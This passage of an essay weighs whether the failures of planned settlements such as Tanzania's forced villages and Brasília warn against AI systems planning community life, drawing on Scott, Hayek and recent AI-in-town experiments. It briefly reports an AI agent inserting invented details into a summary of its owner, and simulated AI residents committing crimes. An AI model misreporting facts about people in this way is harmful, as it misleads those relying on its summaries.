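# Do failed planned settlements warn against AI systems designing ways of life?

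## What is being compared

A planned settlement is a village, town or city whose layout planners decided before its residents arrived. Governments of very different kinds built them in the twentieth century. Brazil built a new capital, Brasília, in under four years, and Tanzania forced rural people into new villages in the 1970s. Sometimes planners drew only the streets and plots and left the rest to the residents. Often they also chose where people would shop and who their neighbours would be. Brasília's planners, for example, grouped residents by occupation. In some farming schemes, officials also decided that residents would work the land in common.

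Several of the best-known planned settlements failed. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the most influential explanation in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), and other writers have since applied it to computing. If officials with plans and statistics did so badly at designing how people live, perhaps an AI system would too. Whether that follows depends on what the AI system would be designing and why the settlements failed.

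### Four terms

A *way of life* is the pattern of work, home, family, worship, leisure and mutual obligation that a group shares. In a fishing village where the boats leave before dawn, for example, the early start determines when families eat and when the school opens. The harbour festival falls in the month when fish are scarce, and a crew looks after the widow of a man lost at sea. Nobody planned this pattern, and changing one part of it, such as the hour the boats leave, disturbs the others.

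*Legibility* is Scott's term for how far an authority can read and record the people and places it governs. One of his examples is a Welshman who gave his name in court as John, son of Thomas, son of William. People in his village knew exactly who he was from that name, but the court knew neither Thomas nor William, so it told him to take the name of his village as a permanent surname. The court could file the new name, but the record no longer showed his kinship. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who wrote Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* just after Scott's death, stresses that states then reshaped society to fit their categories better.

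*High modernism* is Scott's name for the belief that experts can redesign society by scientific principles, in his words "a sweeping, rational engineering of all aspects of social life". An official holds this belief if he calculates the floor space, shops and car journeys per head for a city before anyone lives there, and takes the figures to show how its residents ought to live.

*Metis*, a Greek word, is practical knowledge gained by long experience in a particular place. A farmer who can tell from the feel of the soil that it is too early to sow has metis, and so do neighbours who have learned over the years to get along tolerably well. Scott contrasted it with *techne*, knowledge that people can state completely as rules and principles, like those in an engineering manual.

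### Three degrees of AI design

"AI designing how people live" could mean a phone app or a government, so a fixed example helps. In an invented new town of 5,000 people, an AI system plans the housing, work hours, schooling and shared calendar. It matches households to flats, staggers shifts so that the buses do not fill up, decides when the school day begins, and picks the market days and holidays. The example leaves open who controls the system, whether the residents knew what they were joining, and how hard it would be for them to leave, because much of the disagreement is about those points.

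The lightest degree of design is advice to one person. The system tells a nurse in the town that an earlier shift would let her collect her son from school. She can ignore it, and poor advice would mainly harm her and her family.

A heavier degree of design is setting a community's defaults and rules. A default applies to anyone who does nothing. For example, school starts at nine unless the parents ask for something else. Rules cover things like quiet hours or the order of the housing queue. Residents still arrange their own lives within these limits, but a mistake now affects everyone at once.

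The most extensive form is planning and running the whole community, as in the town described above. The system decides on flats, shifts, school terms and holidays together and keeps adjusting them. If the nurse's shift doesn't suit her, she cannot easily change it alone, because the bus, the school day and her flat all depend on the same plan.

Scott wrote about attempts to plan whole communities, so their failure bears most directly on an AI system that did the same, and much less on one that only gives advice. But advice and planning overlap. If one system gives 3,000 of the 5,000 residents the same advice about when to shop, the shops will open at that hour, and the advice becomes something like a rule for the other 2,000.

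### What AI systems do in communities now

A few searches of recent news found no community where an AI system plans daily life, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The searches did find a fair amount of AI advice, some experiments with collective decisions, and several announcements.

The nearest real case is a four-week experiment at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in northern California where several hundred people live together, share meals, and take part in talks and projects. In June 2026 participants could claim personal AI agents, programs built on language models that look things up and act for their owners. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, an account by the experiment's organisers at Cosmos Institute, reports 239 agents. An agent could read the village calendar, recommend events, reply to invitations, and negotiate introductions with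 other people's agents. The matching software found 9,688 possible connections and showed participants 572, of which they took up 147.

This was mostly advice. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published a plan predicting that people would hand over calendars and logistics within days, and introductions slowly or not at all. Residents did ask practical questions first, such as where dinner was and which sessions suited them. The plan also predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with inactive ones. Residents accepted about a quarter of the introductions they received, but that figure alone cannot test the prediction because it does not show how many people those with inactive agents met on their own.

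Within weeks the village also had something close to AI rule-setting. Residents created 82 AI personas, each with written values, to divide a $10,000 community fund over ten rounds. In each round, the participating personas estimated how much extra value a proposal would yield at different levels of funding, and an optimising program used the estimates to allocate $1,000. The residents did not confirm the final split before it went on the public ledger. One owner said their persona voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. On a separate forum, agents worked on a constitution for themselves.

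The organisers considered a simpler design, with one central AI for the whole village, but rejected it because they wanted each agent to belong to its user. So even here nobody tried whole-community planning. The participants were also unusual in having signed up for a month of technology experiments, so their patience with the agents is weak evidence of how an ordinary town would respond.

Town halls use AI mostly for paperwork. Owens (2026), in *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center*, describes the tools he has brought in as mayor of Mableton, Georgia, where 60 employees serve nearly 80,000 people. One checks permit applications before residents submit them, since eight in ten used to arrive incomplete. Another finds past zoning decisions on similar plots. He writes that the tools "do not make decisions". A Czech village is testing a digital double of its mayor that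 answers questions about events, rubbish collection and repairs, according to 444's *AI-avatár helyettesíti a polgármestert egy cseh faluban* (2026).

Humppila, a Finnish municipality of about 2,000 people, has gone further. Its council abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director to save €150,000. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä* reports that, according to the municipal manager, staff now do both jobs with the help of AI, and that Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman has opened an inquiry into how the municipality keeps its decisions lawful. According to Леви, in *«Официальных полномочий нейросети не передавали»*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, several employees took over the technical director's duties, and the manager does the administrative director's work herself, using AI agents to help with draft decisions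 and contracts. The AI has no official powers. It does help draw up work schedules at the kindergarten, a small use that comes closer than any of the other cases to a system arranging people's working hours.

Officials may hand over more to AI systems in the future. *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?* (Jieutsa, 2026) draws on interviews with eleven city managers in Quebec about imagined scenarios. It describes a shift toward "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise automated systems instead of running services themselves. The interviews are evidence of what managers expect or would accept, but they don't show what any city does.

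Companies are building towns as well. Toyota is developing Woven City at the foot of Mount Fuji, where residents try out products before they go on sale. Mynavi News' *トヨタの実証都市「Woven City」、始動から1年で約30件の実証が進行* (2026) puts the population after one year at about 160 people in 80 households, with about 30 trials so far and about 2,000 residents planned eventually. The current number of residents may be lower. 24 Kanal's *Что тестируют в городе будущего Toyota Woven City* describes the 160 as participants in the trials, some of them from neighbouring towns, and ecomento's *Toyota startet erste Projektphase in Modellstadt Woven City* (2026) says 100 people in 50 households have lived there since April. On any of these counts, the invented town is at least thirty times larger than Woven City is today.

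Two of the trials matter here. Toyota's subsidiary is preparing a new version of its video-analysis system that will describe events in the town in words, infer their causes and pick out particular actions by people. This would make the town legible in a way no census could. 24 Kanal reports that a start-up called NationX will work on an AI platform that combines data on residents and infrastructure to find the best decisions for the city as a whole. If the platform ends up running anything, that would be a step toward whole-community planning, but for now the trial is only planned. The "AI cognitive city" Aion Sentia is also still planned. According to Khaleej Times' *World's first AI city in Abu Dhabi by 2027* (2025), it will offer its residents predictive services and automated infrastructure.

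In *Emergence World* (2026), an AI system administers an entire town, but the town is a simulation and its ten residents are AI agents too. The residents propose laws and vote on them, and an administrator agent carries out any proposal that wins 70% of the vote, including constitutional amendments and the removal of residents. The start-up behind it ran the town five times under identical rules, four times with a single model and once with a mixture. Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026) reports that the results had little in common. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in 15 days, while those running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 and died out in four days. One run per model is too few to rank the models, but the differences are some reason to doubt that AI systems are all one kind of planner. Since no people live in the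 town, the simulation cannot test whether an AI administrator would understand human residents.

### The argument from analogy

With no AI-planned town to study, people who want to know how one would turn out reason from the settlements that officials planned. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Planned settlements failed the people who lived in them.
2. A certain cause explains those failures.
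3. An AI system that designed a way of life would share that cause.
4. So AI design of ways of life will probably fail as well.

Step 2 matters most, because without it the argument rests on a loose resemblance, and a critic can easily reply that software is not a ministry. If the settlements failed because their planners lacked the residents' metis, then the question about the town of 5,000 is whether the system that sets its school hours and holidays would lack it too. Surface differences, such as whether the planner used a drawing board or a language model, would not matter. In any case, the conclusion is a claim about likelihood, and it needs a measure of failure, since a settlement may miss its planners' targets and still be a decent place to live.

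The argument can fail at step 1, if we have misread the record. People write books about disasters but seldom about dull, adequate new towns. The political scientist David Laitin, who admired *Seeing Like a State*, complained that Scott selected his evidence and made little attempt to weigh contrary cases. The proportion of failures matters a great deal, because ten ruined towns out of twelve would be a strong warning about planning itself, while ten out of four hundred would mainly be a reason to find out what those ten had in common.

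The argument can also fail at step 3, because an AI system may lack whatever caused the failures. Farrell sees "marked similarities" between the bureaucrats of the 1960s and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who trust algorithms to produce a more harmonious world, which supports the analogy. But he also points out that a large language model, though it simplifies the text it learns from, is "not a rule or anything like one", and is neither techne nor metis. If the old schemes failed because planners worked from explicit rules, an AI planner might avoid that fault, though Farrell leaves open whether it would. Even if it did, the town might not succeed, because AI systems have faults of their own. For example, one of the agents at Edge Esmeralda included invented details in a summary of its owner, whereas a census form omits most details about a person but doesn't invent any.

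The remaining weak point is step 2, because the usual explanation of the failures may be wrong even if the failures are real. Russell Hardin, another political scientist, reviewed Scott's book and concluded that Soviet collective farming failed because it gave people bad incentives, not because it neglected local knowledge. Scott himself thought the worst disasters required four conditions together, including an authoritarian state. Some of these cases do differ sharply in compulsion. Woven City received more than 1,000 applications when it sought residents in 2025, whereas Tanzania forced people into its villages.

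A different cause does not necessarily remove the worry about the AI planner, because step 3 must be repeated with that cause. If the settlements failed because planners were ignorant, we need to find out what the system in the town of 5,000 can learn about its residents. If they failed because residents had no way to refuse, a system that knew the nurse's circumstances perfectly could still keep her on a shift she had asked to leave.

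## The case that planners cannot know enough

On one reading of the record, planned settlements failed because their planners did not and could not know enough about the places and people they were planning for. Residents know things about their soil, their weather and one another that no survey collects, so plans drawn up by outsiders leave that knowledge out. Moving people also destroys part of it, because much of what a farmer knows about one hillside is useless on another. If this reading is right, it is a serious warning about AI, since a planner with a far better computer and kinder aims than the old ministries would still lack the residents' knowledge.

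### Tanzania's villages

Tanzania suits the argument because few people doubt that its leader meant well. Julius Nyerere, who led the country from independence in 1961, wanted rural families to live close together, farm partly in common, and have clean water, a clinic and a primary school nearby. Most lived in scattered homesteads beside their fields, where the government found it hard to provide these services. Nyerere called his ideal *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for fraternity.

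The policy began with volunteers. Around the time of independence, a group of farmers founded a communal village at Litowa, in the southern region of Ruvuma, and it did well enough that others nearby copied it. The Arusha Declaration of February 1967 committed the country to socialism, and ujamaa villages became the policy for the countryside. Nyerere insisted that people join by choice. But the ruling party distrusted villages that ran themselves, and in 1969 it dissolved the association that linked the ones in Ruvuma, breaking up villages whose members had worked out for themselves how to live communally.

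Elsewhere most farmers stayed where they were. Work on communal fields earned them little, and they had their own crops to look after. By 1973, according to official figures, about two million people, perhaps 15% of the population, lived in ujamaa villages. Late that year Nyerere gave up on persuasion and ordered the whole rural population into villages by 1976. In this campaign, Operation Vijiji, officials and militia loaded families and their belongings onto lorries. In some districts they pulled down or burned houses so that nobody could go back.

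Nobody knows exactly how many people moved. Scott estimates at least five million. The anthropologist John Shao cites Nyerere's count of over seven million between September 1973 and June 1975 and another four million by the end of 1976. That count probably includes people whom officials registered but who did not move. Party officials often recorded old villages as new ones to improve their results, and the 1974 campaign in the Rufiji valley did not always require anyone to move. Even Scott's figure is nearly a third of the population of about 16 million.

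Officials chose the sites in a hurry, preferring places beside a main road that lorries and inspectors could reach. By Scott's account, they paid much less attention to water, firewood or soil. The model village was much the same everywhere, with houses in rows around a school and a meeting hall and large communal fields outside. Each village had at least 250 households, and each household had about an acre for its own crops. Officials also divided the village into small cells, which made it easier to pass on the party's instructions.

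Much of Tanzania is semi-arid, and people there had adapted by spreading their farming and herding over a lot of land. They cropped a field for a few years and then left it fallow for many, while herders moved with the seasons to find pasture. After the move, hundreds of households had to farm the same ring of land year after year. A family's old fields might be hours away, too far to guard against birds and wild pigs, and people in the south-east had to leave their cashew trees behind. A farmer who knew which corner of his old field flooded, and which weeds were a sign of tired soil, did not know these things about his new field. Scott thought this was among the worst of the damage, because it turned skilled farmers into something close to unskilled labourers, who then really did need instructions from the agricultural officers.

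Farm output fell in many places afterwards and rose slightly in a few. Agricultural output per head collapsed over the second decade of independence, and in the mid-1970s the government had to import large amounts of food. It abandoned the policy in the 1980s. Many families tried to go home and ended up in land disputes that lasted decades.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to villagization, because other shocks came at about the same time. A drought hit the country in 1974 and 1975, the price of oil jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, and Tanzania went to war with Uganda in between. The economist Andrew Coulson checked rainfall figures for the decade and found that they did not account for the food shortages. This does not rule out drought entirely, because a harvest can fail in one region without showing up in national rainfall figures, but drought is a poor explanation for a decline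 that lasted for years. It also fits poorly with the pattern across crops, since the only cereals whose production fell outright were sorghum and millet, which cope best with dry conditions.

The same pattern also complicates the argument about knowledge. Farmers probably grew less sorghum and millet because people in the towns disliked them and would not buy them. Export crops also did worse than crops for the home market, which suggests that prices and buyers mattered a good deal. Oil prices are harder to rule out as a cause than drought. Most farmers used hand hoes, so expensive fuel cannot have hurt their yields much directly, but it raised the price of transport and imported goods, and farmers have less reason to grow a surplus when there is little in the shops to buy. Compulsion is another possible explanation, since people seldom work hard on fields they did not choose. Villagization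 very likely made a bad decade worse, but the output figures cannot show by how much, or whether planners' ignorance was the reason.

The record looks better when judged by Nyerere's own aims. Primary school enrolment rose from 25% of the age group in 1960 to 72% in 1985, and life expectancy rose from 37 in 1960 to 52 in 1984. Scholars dispute whether the country needed large villages to achieve this, and life expectancy was rising in much of Africa at the time, so the policy cannot explain all of the gains. Still, the planners evidently knew how to put a school where children could walk to it, even though they did not know how to farm there. An AI planner might be similarly uneven, and do well on the parts of a town that are much alike everywhere.

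### Brasília without corners

Most of Brasília's first residents came because they wanted the work, or because the government paid its staff extra to go, so the city shows what planners can miss even when they are not forcing people from their homes. The anthropologist James Holston did fieldwork there in the early 1980s and described the results in *The Modernist City* (1989).

Lúcio Costa's plan for Brasília separated the city into zones for work, housing and leisure, and joined them with fast roads. Families lived in superblocks, groups of similar apartment buildings on open lawns with a school and shops nearby. According to Holston, the planners wanted these buildings to change Brazilian society. A senior official and his driver would live in the same kind of block and send their children to the same school, and in time the social distinctions of the old cities would fade.

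In those older cities, houses and shops stood wall to wall along the street, where people did business and met by chance at the corner. Costa's plan abolished this kind of street. The buildings stood apart, and the roads were for cars. Residents complained to Holston that the city had no street corners, meaning that they never ran into anybody. They called the effect of living there *brasilite*, as if it were a disease. Indoors they missed the *copa*, a room beside the kitchen where middle-class families ate and sat together, which the architects had left out of the new flats.

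Then the residents began to change things. The plan had the local shops open onto the lawns of the superblocks, with the road behind them for deliveries. Customers and shopkeepers preferred the road, so shopkeepers moved their entrances and signs to that side, and these stretches came to resemble ordinary shopping streets. Many of the better-off left their flats for detached houses across the lake, which undid much of the mixing of classes.

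The plan's largest omission was housing for the workers who built the city, because the government expected them to leave after the inauguration in April 1960. The workers occupied empty land and organised. They also borrowed national symbols, which made it embarrassing to evict them, and named one illegal settlement after the president's wife. The government responded by founding satellite towns, the first in 1958. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements that nobody had anticipated, while the planned city held less than half the people its planners had expected.

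Holston thinks the plan worked against its own aims. Its planners treated Brasília as a fresh start, but the workers to build it had to come from the existing Brazil. To protect the plan, officials had to keep those workers out of the city, which recreated the rich centre and poor outskirts the planners had hoped to leave behind. The geographer Alan Gilbert, reviewing the book, thought its sections on segregation needed more hard data but did not think this undermined Holston's credibility. There is also some reason to discount the first residents' complaints, since new arrivals naturally compare a new city with the one they left. The superblocks later became expensive, so many people must have liked something about them.

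The construction workers are a weak example for the argument about knowledge, because officials could see them every day and chose to exclude them. The street corner is a much better example. The planners did not want a lonely city, and they knew what a corner was. But when they looked at the old street, they saw traffic, noise and disorder, and missed how people benefited from standing around on it.

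### Metis, dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge

Scott explains this kind of blindness by arguing that much of what makes a place work is metis, knowledge that people practise without writing it down. In the Malaysian village where he once lived, he writes, red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An old man knew that small black ants nested in the fronds of a certain palm and fought red ants. He laid old fronds at the foot of the tree and waited for the eggs to hatch, and the black ants drove the red ones off. He knew this because he had spent decades watching insects in one place where he cared about the fruit, and no research institute would have paid anyone to find it out.

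Scott also used metis to explain what happens when workers protest by following every regulation to the letter. Taxi drivers in Paris have done this with the traffic code, bringing traffic to a halt, so the rules must normally depend on drivers knowing when to bend them. An authority that plans a whole community on paper has only the rules, and must hope that residents supply this practical knowledge. Brasília's shopkeepers were able to supply it because officials let them move their doors.

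The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about economies in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He separated scientific knowledge, which people can state as general rules, from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. *AI won’t fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay on whether AI systems could replace markets, gives the example of a farmer who knows that one field drains badly in its south-east corner. Millions of people hold knowledge like this, and an economy needs all of it. Hayek argued that no single mind can gather it, which economists call the knowledge problem. His solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin economises without having to learn why.

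Prices cover only part of a way of life. The planner of the town of 5,000 cannot learn from prices how much it matters to a grandmother that school ends before the market closes. Scott agreed with much of Hayek's diagnosis but did not share his confidence in markets, because he thought big business could erase local differences as thoroughly as a ministry could. Only Hayek's diagnosis therefore applies to settlements, and the town would need some way besides markets to use what its residents know.

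Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, explained why some of this knowledge is so hard to collect. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote. Almost no one who can ride a bicycle could describe the steering corrections that keep it upright. Polanyi thought that a person using this tacit knowledge relies on many cues at once to perceive a single whole. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending his loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences one impression. If her head office asked her to list the cues, the list would leave out much of what she knows.

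Which of these problems a planner has makes a practical difference. Parents in thousands of households can each state their working hours, so a questionnaire would collect them. A questionnaire would reveal much less of what the bank manager knows. Watching her at work might reveal more, and AI systems can watch a great many people at once.

### Data as a selection

Planners have hoped before that computers would solve the knowledge problem. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought that an electronic machine could do a market's calculations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the cost. Chile's socialist government began a similar project with telex machines in 1971, which ended with the 1973 coup. Central planning has therefore never had a fair trial with ample computing power. Cosmos Institute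 argues that more computing power would not have helped, because the lack of it was never the main obstacle.

One argument that planners cannot know enough is that someone has to choose which data to record. A bank training an AI system to do a manager's job, for example, might record the words spoken in loan meetings, some financial figures and the outcome of each loan, but not the handshakes or the pauses. Whoever made that list relied on their own sense of what matters in a loan meeting, which is the judgment the bank hoped to automate. On this view, the system can find patterns within the categories people gave it but cannot detect when those categories are wrong.

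Villagization fits this description well. Officials counted villages and the people in them, and those numbers rose sharply. The counts left out fallow land and the walk to a family's old fields, so the programme could look successful on paper while harvests were falling.

It is less clear that the description fits modern AI. Polanyi used driving as an example of tacit knowledge, and wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. The institute concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well. Polanyi was right about theory, since engineers did not build these cars by writing down what drivers know. They trained neural networks on huge amounts of driving data, and the networks picked out patterns that no engineer had listed. So a machine can acquire something that does the same job as a skill even when people cannot state that skill. Erik Brynjolfsson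 and Zoë Hitzig, whom the institute is partly answering, expect AI to capture a good deal of tacit knowledge through cameras, sensors and language.

The institute replies that driving is a narrow case, in which the car has to see and respond within tight physical limits. The bank manager has to interpret a person, which the institute regards as a different kind of task that more computing would not solve. It adds that AI systems excel at chess but struggle with complicated social reasoning games. That last point describes current performance and could quickly go out of date. Driving is also less purely physical than the institute suggests. A driver nearing a crossing has to guess whether the woman at the kerb is about to step out or is waiting for a friend, and so does a self-driving car.

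A firmer distinction is how mistakes come to light. If a car makes a mistake at the crossing, it brakes hard or hits someone, everybody agrees that something went wrong, and engineers can replay the scene in simulation thousands of times. If a planner picks the wrong festival days, the festival may take ten years to lose its meaning, residents will disagree about whether it has, and nobody can rerun the decade.

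The institute also thinks that the bank manager notices so much because she has something to lose. She has to keep the customer, protect her own reputation and answer to the bank, and she cannot reduce these to one number. An AI system that learns by raising a score would need somebody to do that, and "a reward function can't evaluate its own weights". Having a stake probably sharpens attention, but it is not the only thing that does. Holston, a visitor to Brasília, saw what the corner was for when its planners had not. The point about scores is stronger. If the town's system weighs punctual buses against families' evenings together, no amount of data about buses or evenings will show that the weights are right. A human council has the same difficulty, but residents can tell councillors that they are weighing the wrong things. A system that reads plain language could respond to the same complaint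 if whoever runs it lets complaints change the score.

### Knowledge that comes from acting

Some knowledge does not exist until people act, so a planner cannot collect it beforehand, however carefully it watches. Cosmos Institute takes this idea from Hayek, who thought that competition creates much of the knowledge that economies depend on. The institute's main example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 against his colleagues' objections. People turned out to want one, and the launch had helped create that demand.

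The same is true of ways of life. Costa could hardly have learned from a survey in the 1950s how much people would miss street corners, because almost no one had lived without them.

The Walkman is a slightly odd example for an argument against planners, because Morita was one man near the top of a large company who overruled both his staff and his customers' stated wishes. He started from an observation about stereos on beaches, which a system with enough footage might also have made, although the institute denies that he was recognising a pattern. It calls what he did alertness, and borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts and had not thought to act on them. This is a weak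 reason to doubt AI in particular, since a language model asked what a parent could make from things in a kitchen will produce a long list in seconds.

Morita's gamble was acceptable because nobody had to buy a Walkman, and if it had flopped, Sony would have taken the loss. The institute itself makes this contrast, arguing that an entrepreneur who is wrong loses his own capital, while a society that gave up its price system would be making an irreversible bet.

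A planner cannot design a good town entirely in advance, but it may still learn by trying things. An AI system could start school half an hour later in one neighbourhood for a term, see what families do, and learn something nobody had known before. However, the families would suffer from its bad ideas, and it would only try the ideas it happened to have. Residents left to themselves try things all the time, as when two nurses swap shifts or somebody starts a shared Sunday lunch. If the system fixes shifts and the calendar too tightly for people to do this, it cuts off a source of the knowledge it needs.

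### Planning changes the people planned for

The institute's last argument is that a plan changes what the planner is trying to understand. People's wants change when they trade with others and when they live under a plan, so there is no stable economy to measure. Tanzania is a simple example of people adjusting to a plan. Once the party wanted to see new villages, its officials reported them, sometimes by relabelling old ones, and the figures became less reliable as the campaign went on.

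Reactions like these do not make planning impossible if the planner can predict them. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can, under fairly general conditions, publish one that still comes true. Imagine that 840 people in the town of 5,000 would take the eight o'clock bus if nobody told them anything. Whenever the system publishes a forecast, some of them avoid the crowd, at a rate of four people for every ten passengers in the forecast. If the system forecasts 840, then 336 people travel at another time, only 504 turn up, and the forecast is wrong. The system needs a number *f* that remains correct after people have reacted to it:

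*f* = 840 − 0.4*f*, which gives *f* = 600.

If the system forecasts 600 passengers, 240 people stay away and 600 come. It has a fair chance of discovering that four people stay away for every ten it forecasts, because the bus runs every morning and it can compare one month with the next. Nyerere's officials could learn from the voluntary villages, but once the compulsory moves began, they moved millions of people within about three years, leaving little time to learn from one harvest before moving more families.

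This method stops working when a plan changes what people want as well as what they do. Suppose staggered shifts mean most children in the town never eat with both parents on a weekday. They grow up thinking this is normal, and when the system surveys them as adults, they say they are content. Their parents would have called it a loss. The system could know both sets of preferences perfectly and still not know which to serve. But schools, markets and parents also shape what people want, and few people think this makes schools a mistake. The objection is only as strong as the evidence that a whole-community plan would shape people's wants more thoroughly, or leave them less room to object.

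Cosmos Institute concedes that someone might one day build a system that overcomes all these difficulties, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect it. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to abolish prices. A commenter on the essay thought it set the bar too high and that Scott was a better guide here than Hayek. Total planning may be impossible, the commenter wrote, but a state with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could plan far more than states do now, and do significant damage in the process. This seems the more likely danger for the town of 5,000. If a system handles the buses well, and then the school terms, the council will be tempted to let it plan shifts and holidays too, but its record on buses would be very little evidence that it knew enough to do so.

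## The case that planned settlements often succeed

Tanzania's villages and Brasília are famous largely because of what went wrong there, whereas people soon forget that a successful settlement was planned. Britain built more than twenty New Towns after the Second World War, and most are ordinary places that few foreigners could name.

Looking only at the disasters makes it hard to tell what caused them. If officials ignored local knowledge in all ten of the worst schemes, that would not show that ignoring it caused the failures, because officials might have ignored it in ten successful schemes too. To learn what planning does, researchers need to study settlements that were not selected for their results and compare them with something similar. Economists have done this for a handful of programmes, and the results are much more mixed than those of the famous cases.

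### What Scott left out and what he conceded

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong asked why Scott's book opens with German forestry. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with single species planted for timber. Profits rose for about a century, but then the soil ran short of nutrients, pests spread, and storms knocked down whole stands of same-age trees. DeLong pointed out that Scott could have looked to England instead, where, a century or so earlier, systematic experiments with crop rotation and soil nutrients had taught people how to farm productively without exhausting the land.

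DeLong offers little support for planned settlements, though, because he accepted nearly everything Scott said about them. His main complaint was that Hayek had said it first. He does defend the idea that people can lose metis without being worse off. He quotes Scott's concession that nobody needs to make fire with flint once matches are cheap, and that people gladly gave up scrubbing clothes on river stones. DeLong also thinks that large organisations constantly create metis. For example, pilots learn in a simulator how to handle a 747, and supermarket cashiers learn the flick of the wrist that gets a scanner to read a bar code. If he is right, a new town would lack local knowledge mainly in its early years, as long as its residents had room to develop it.

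Food production is the biggest success a critic of Scott can cite. Most of the world's roughly eight billion people eat crops grown with synthetic fertiliser, improved seed or machinery. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, plant breeders at a few research stations produced high-yielding wheat and rice, and governments spread them across continents. The effort was scientific, standardised and directed from the top, like the schemes in Scott's book, and it saved a great many people from hunger.

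But the Green Revolution is good evidence for general science and much weaker evidence for designing communities. Farmers could try the new seed on one strip of land before planting the rest, while a family taken by lorry to a new village could not test it first. Even with seeds, success in one place did not always carry over to another. The economist Kaivan Munshi found that Indian farmers learned more from their neighbours' results with wheat than with rice, because the rice varieties were more sensitive to local conditions.

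Some poor people may also welcome planning because they want a more predictable life. A farmer who knows his hillside well can still lose a year's food to one late rain, and he might gladly trade some of that knowledge for a wage. In *Poor Economics* (2011), Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo argue that most poor people who run tiny businesses do so because they cannot find a steady job, and that many hope their children will work for the government. Scott says less about this wish for predictability. In the town of 5,000, the nurse might well prefer a fixed shift and a punctual bus to relying on favours and improvisation. But a government employee can quit her job more easily than the nurse can leave a town that has also planned her home and her children's school.

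Scott knew most of this. His subtitle refers only to "certain schemes", and he thought the worst disasters required a state that had made its society legible, a high-modernist faith in planning, an authoritarian government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He wrote that leaders of newly independent countries could not be blamed for hating their colonial past or for being in a hurry. According to Programmable Mutter, he also accepted, somewhat grudgingly, that a tolerable modern life depends on large impersonal systems, and few of the peasants he admired wanted their old life back.

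The book therefore provides little evidence about planned settlements where one or more of the four conditions is missing, for instance because the residents volunteered. An AI-planned town in a democracy would probably lack at least one of them.

### Plots in Tanzanian cities

One of the best-documented successes began in Tanzania in the same decade as the forced moves into villages. With money from the World Bank, the government's Sites and Services programme laid out twelve new neighbourhoods on the edges of seven cities. It marked out plots, laid water mains and built roads, most of them unpaved. Families paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses. Unlike Nyerere's officials in the countryside, the planners did not try to change how anyone earned a living.

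In *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods* (2020), Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues studied what had become of these places by the 2010s. They compared land inside the boundary of each new neighbourhood with land up to 500 metres outside it. Both sides had been open fields when the programme began, and were so close that climate and distance from the city centre could hardly differ. If the houses change abruptly at the boundary, the programme is the likely reason. They divided the land into blocks of 50 by 50 metres and used satellite images of all seven cities and a survey of every building in three of them.

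In the three surveyed cities, buildings inside the line covered about 50% more ground than those outside. They were also 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the programme had not supplied. Satellite images of all seven cities, which include sheds and garages, show a smaller gap in building size, about 12%. Roofs were no better in either the surveys or the images. For Dar es Salaam, the economists estimate that the programme raised the value of land by at least $75 to $100 per square metre of plot, at a cost of no more than $13. They expect smaller gains in cities where land is cheaper.

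Some of this could be because richer people bought the better plots. To check, the economists compared houses that the same person owned inside and outside the new neighbourhoods, and at least two thirds of the difference in quality remained. It is harder to know whether the programme created all the extra value or drew some of it from other parts of the same cities.

The neighbourhoods had the straight lines and registered plots that Scott taught his readers to distrust, but this legibility probably helped the residents. When everyone knows where a plot ends, its owner has less need to spend money on walls to keep others off and more reason to build well. Regular plots also keep the roads clear.

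In the programme's other half, the government put roads and water mains into twelve existing slums, spending about as much per square metre as it did in the new neighbourhoods. It created no formal plots there and largely left the houses where they were. By the 2010s, housing in these areas was no better than housing nearby, and by some measures it was worse. Their roads and water connections were no better either, apparently because they had fallen into disrepair. In Dar es Salaam, people had built on land meant for public use, and nobody maintained the roadside drains. A reader who took from Scott only that planners should leave existing places alone might have expected these areas to do best. The results instead support planning neighbourhoods in advance, but Michaels and colleagues call this evidence descriptive, because people already lived in the slums and no fair comparison exists.

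The poorest households gained least. Officials aimed the plots at households roughly between the 20th and 60th percentiles of income and excluded poorer ones. Richer people moved in over the years, though in 2012 about 45% of adults in the new neighbourhoods still had no more than a primary education.

### Two million settlers in Indonesia

Planning a farming village is harder than planning a street, because the farming has to work too. From 1979 to 1988, Indonesia's Transmigration programme moved two million people from the crowded islands of Java and Bali to new villages on the country's outer islands. Almost all volunteered, and most had been landless labourers. The state gave each household transport, a house and two hectares of land, along with food, seeds and tools for the first few seasons.

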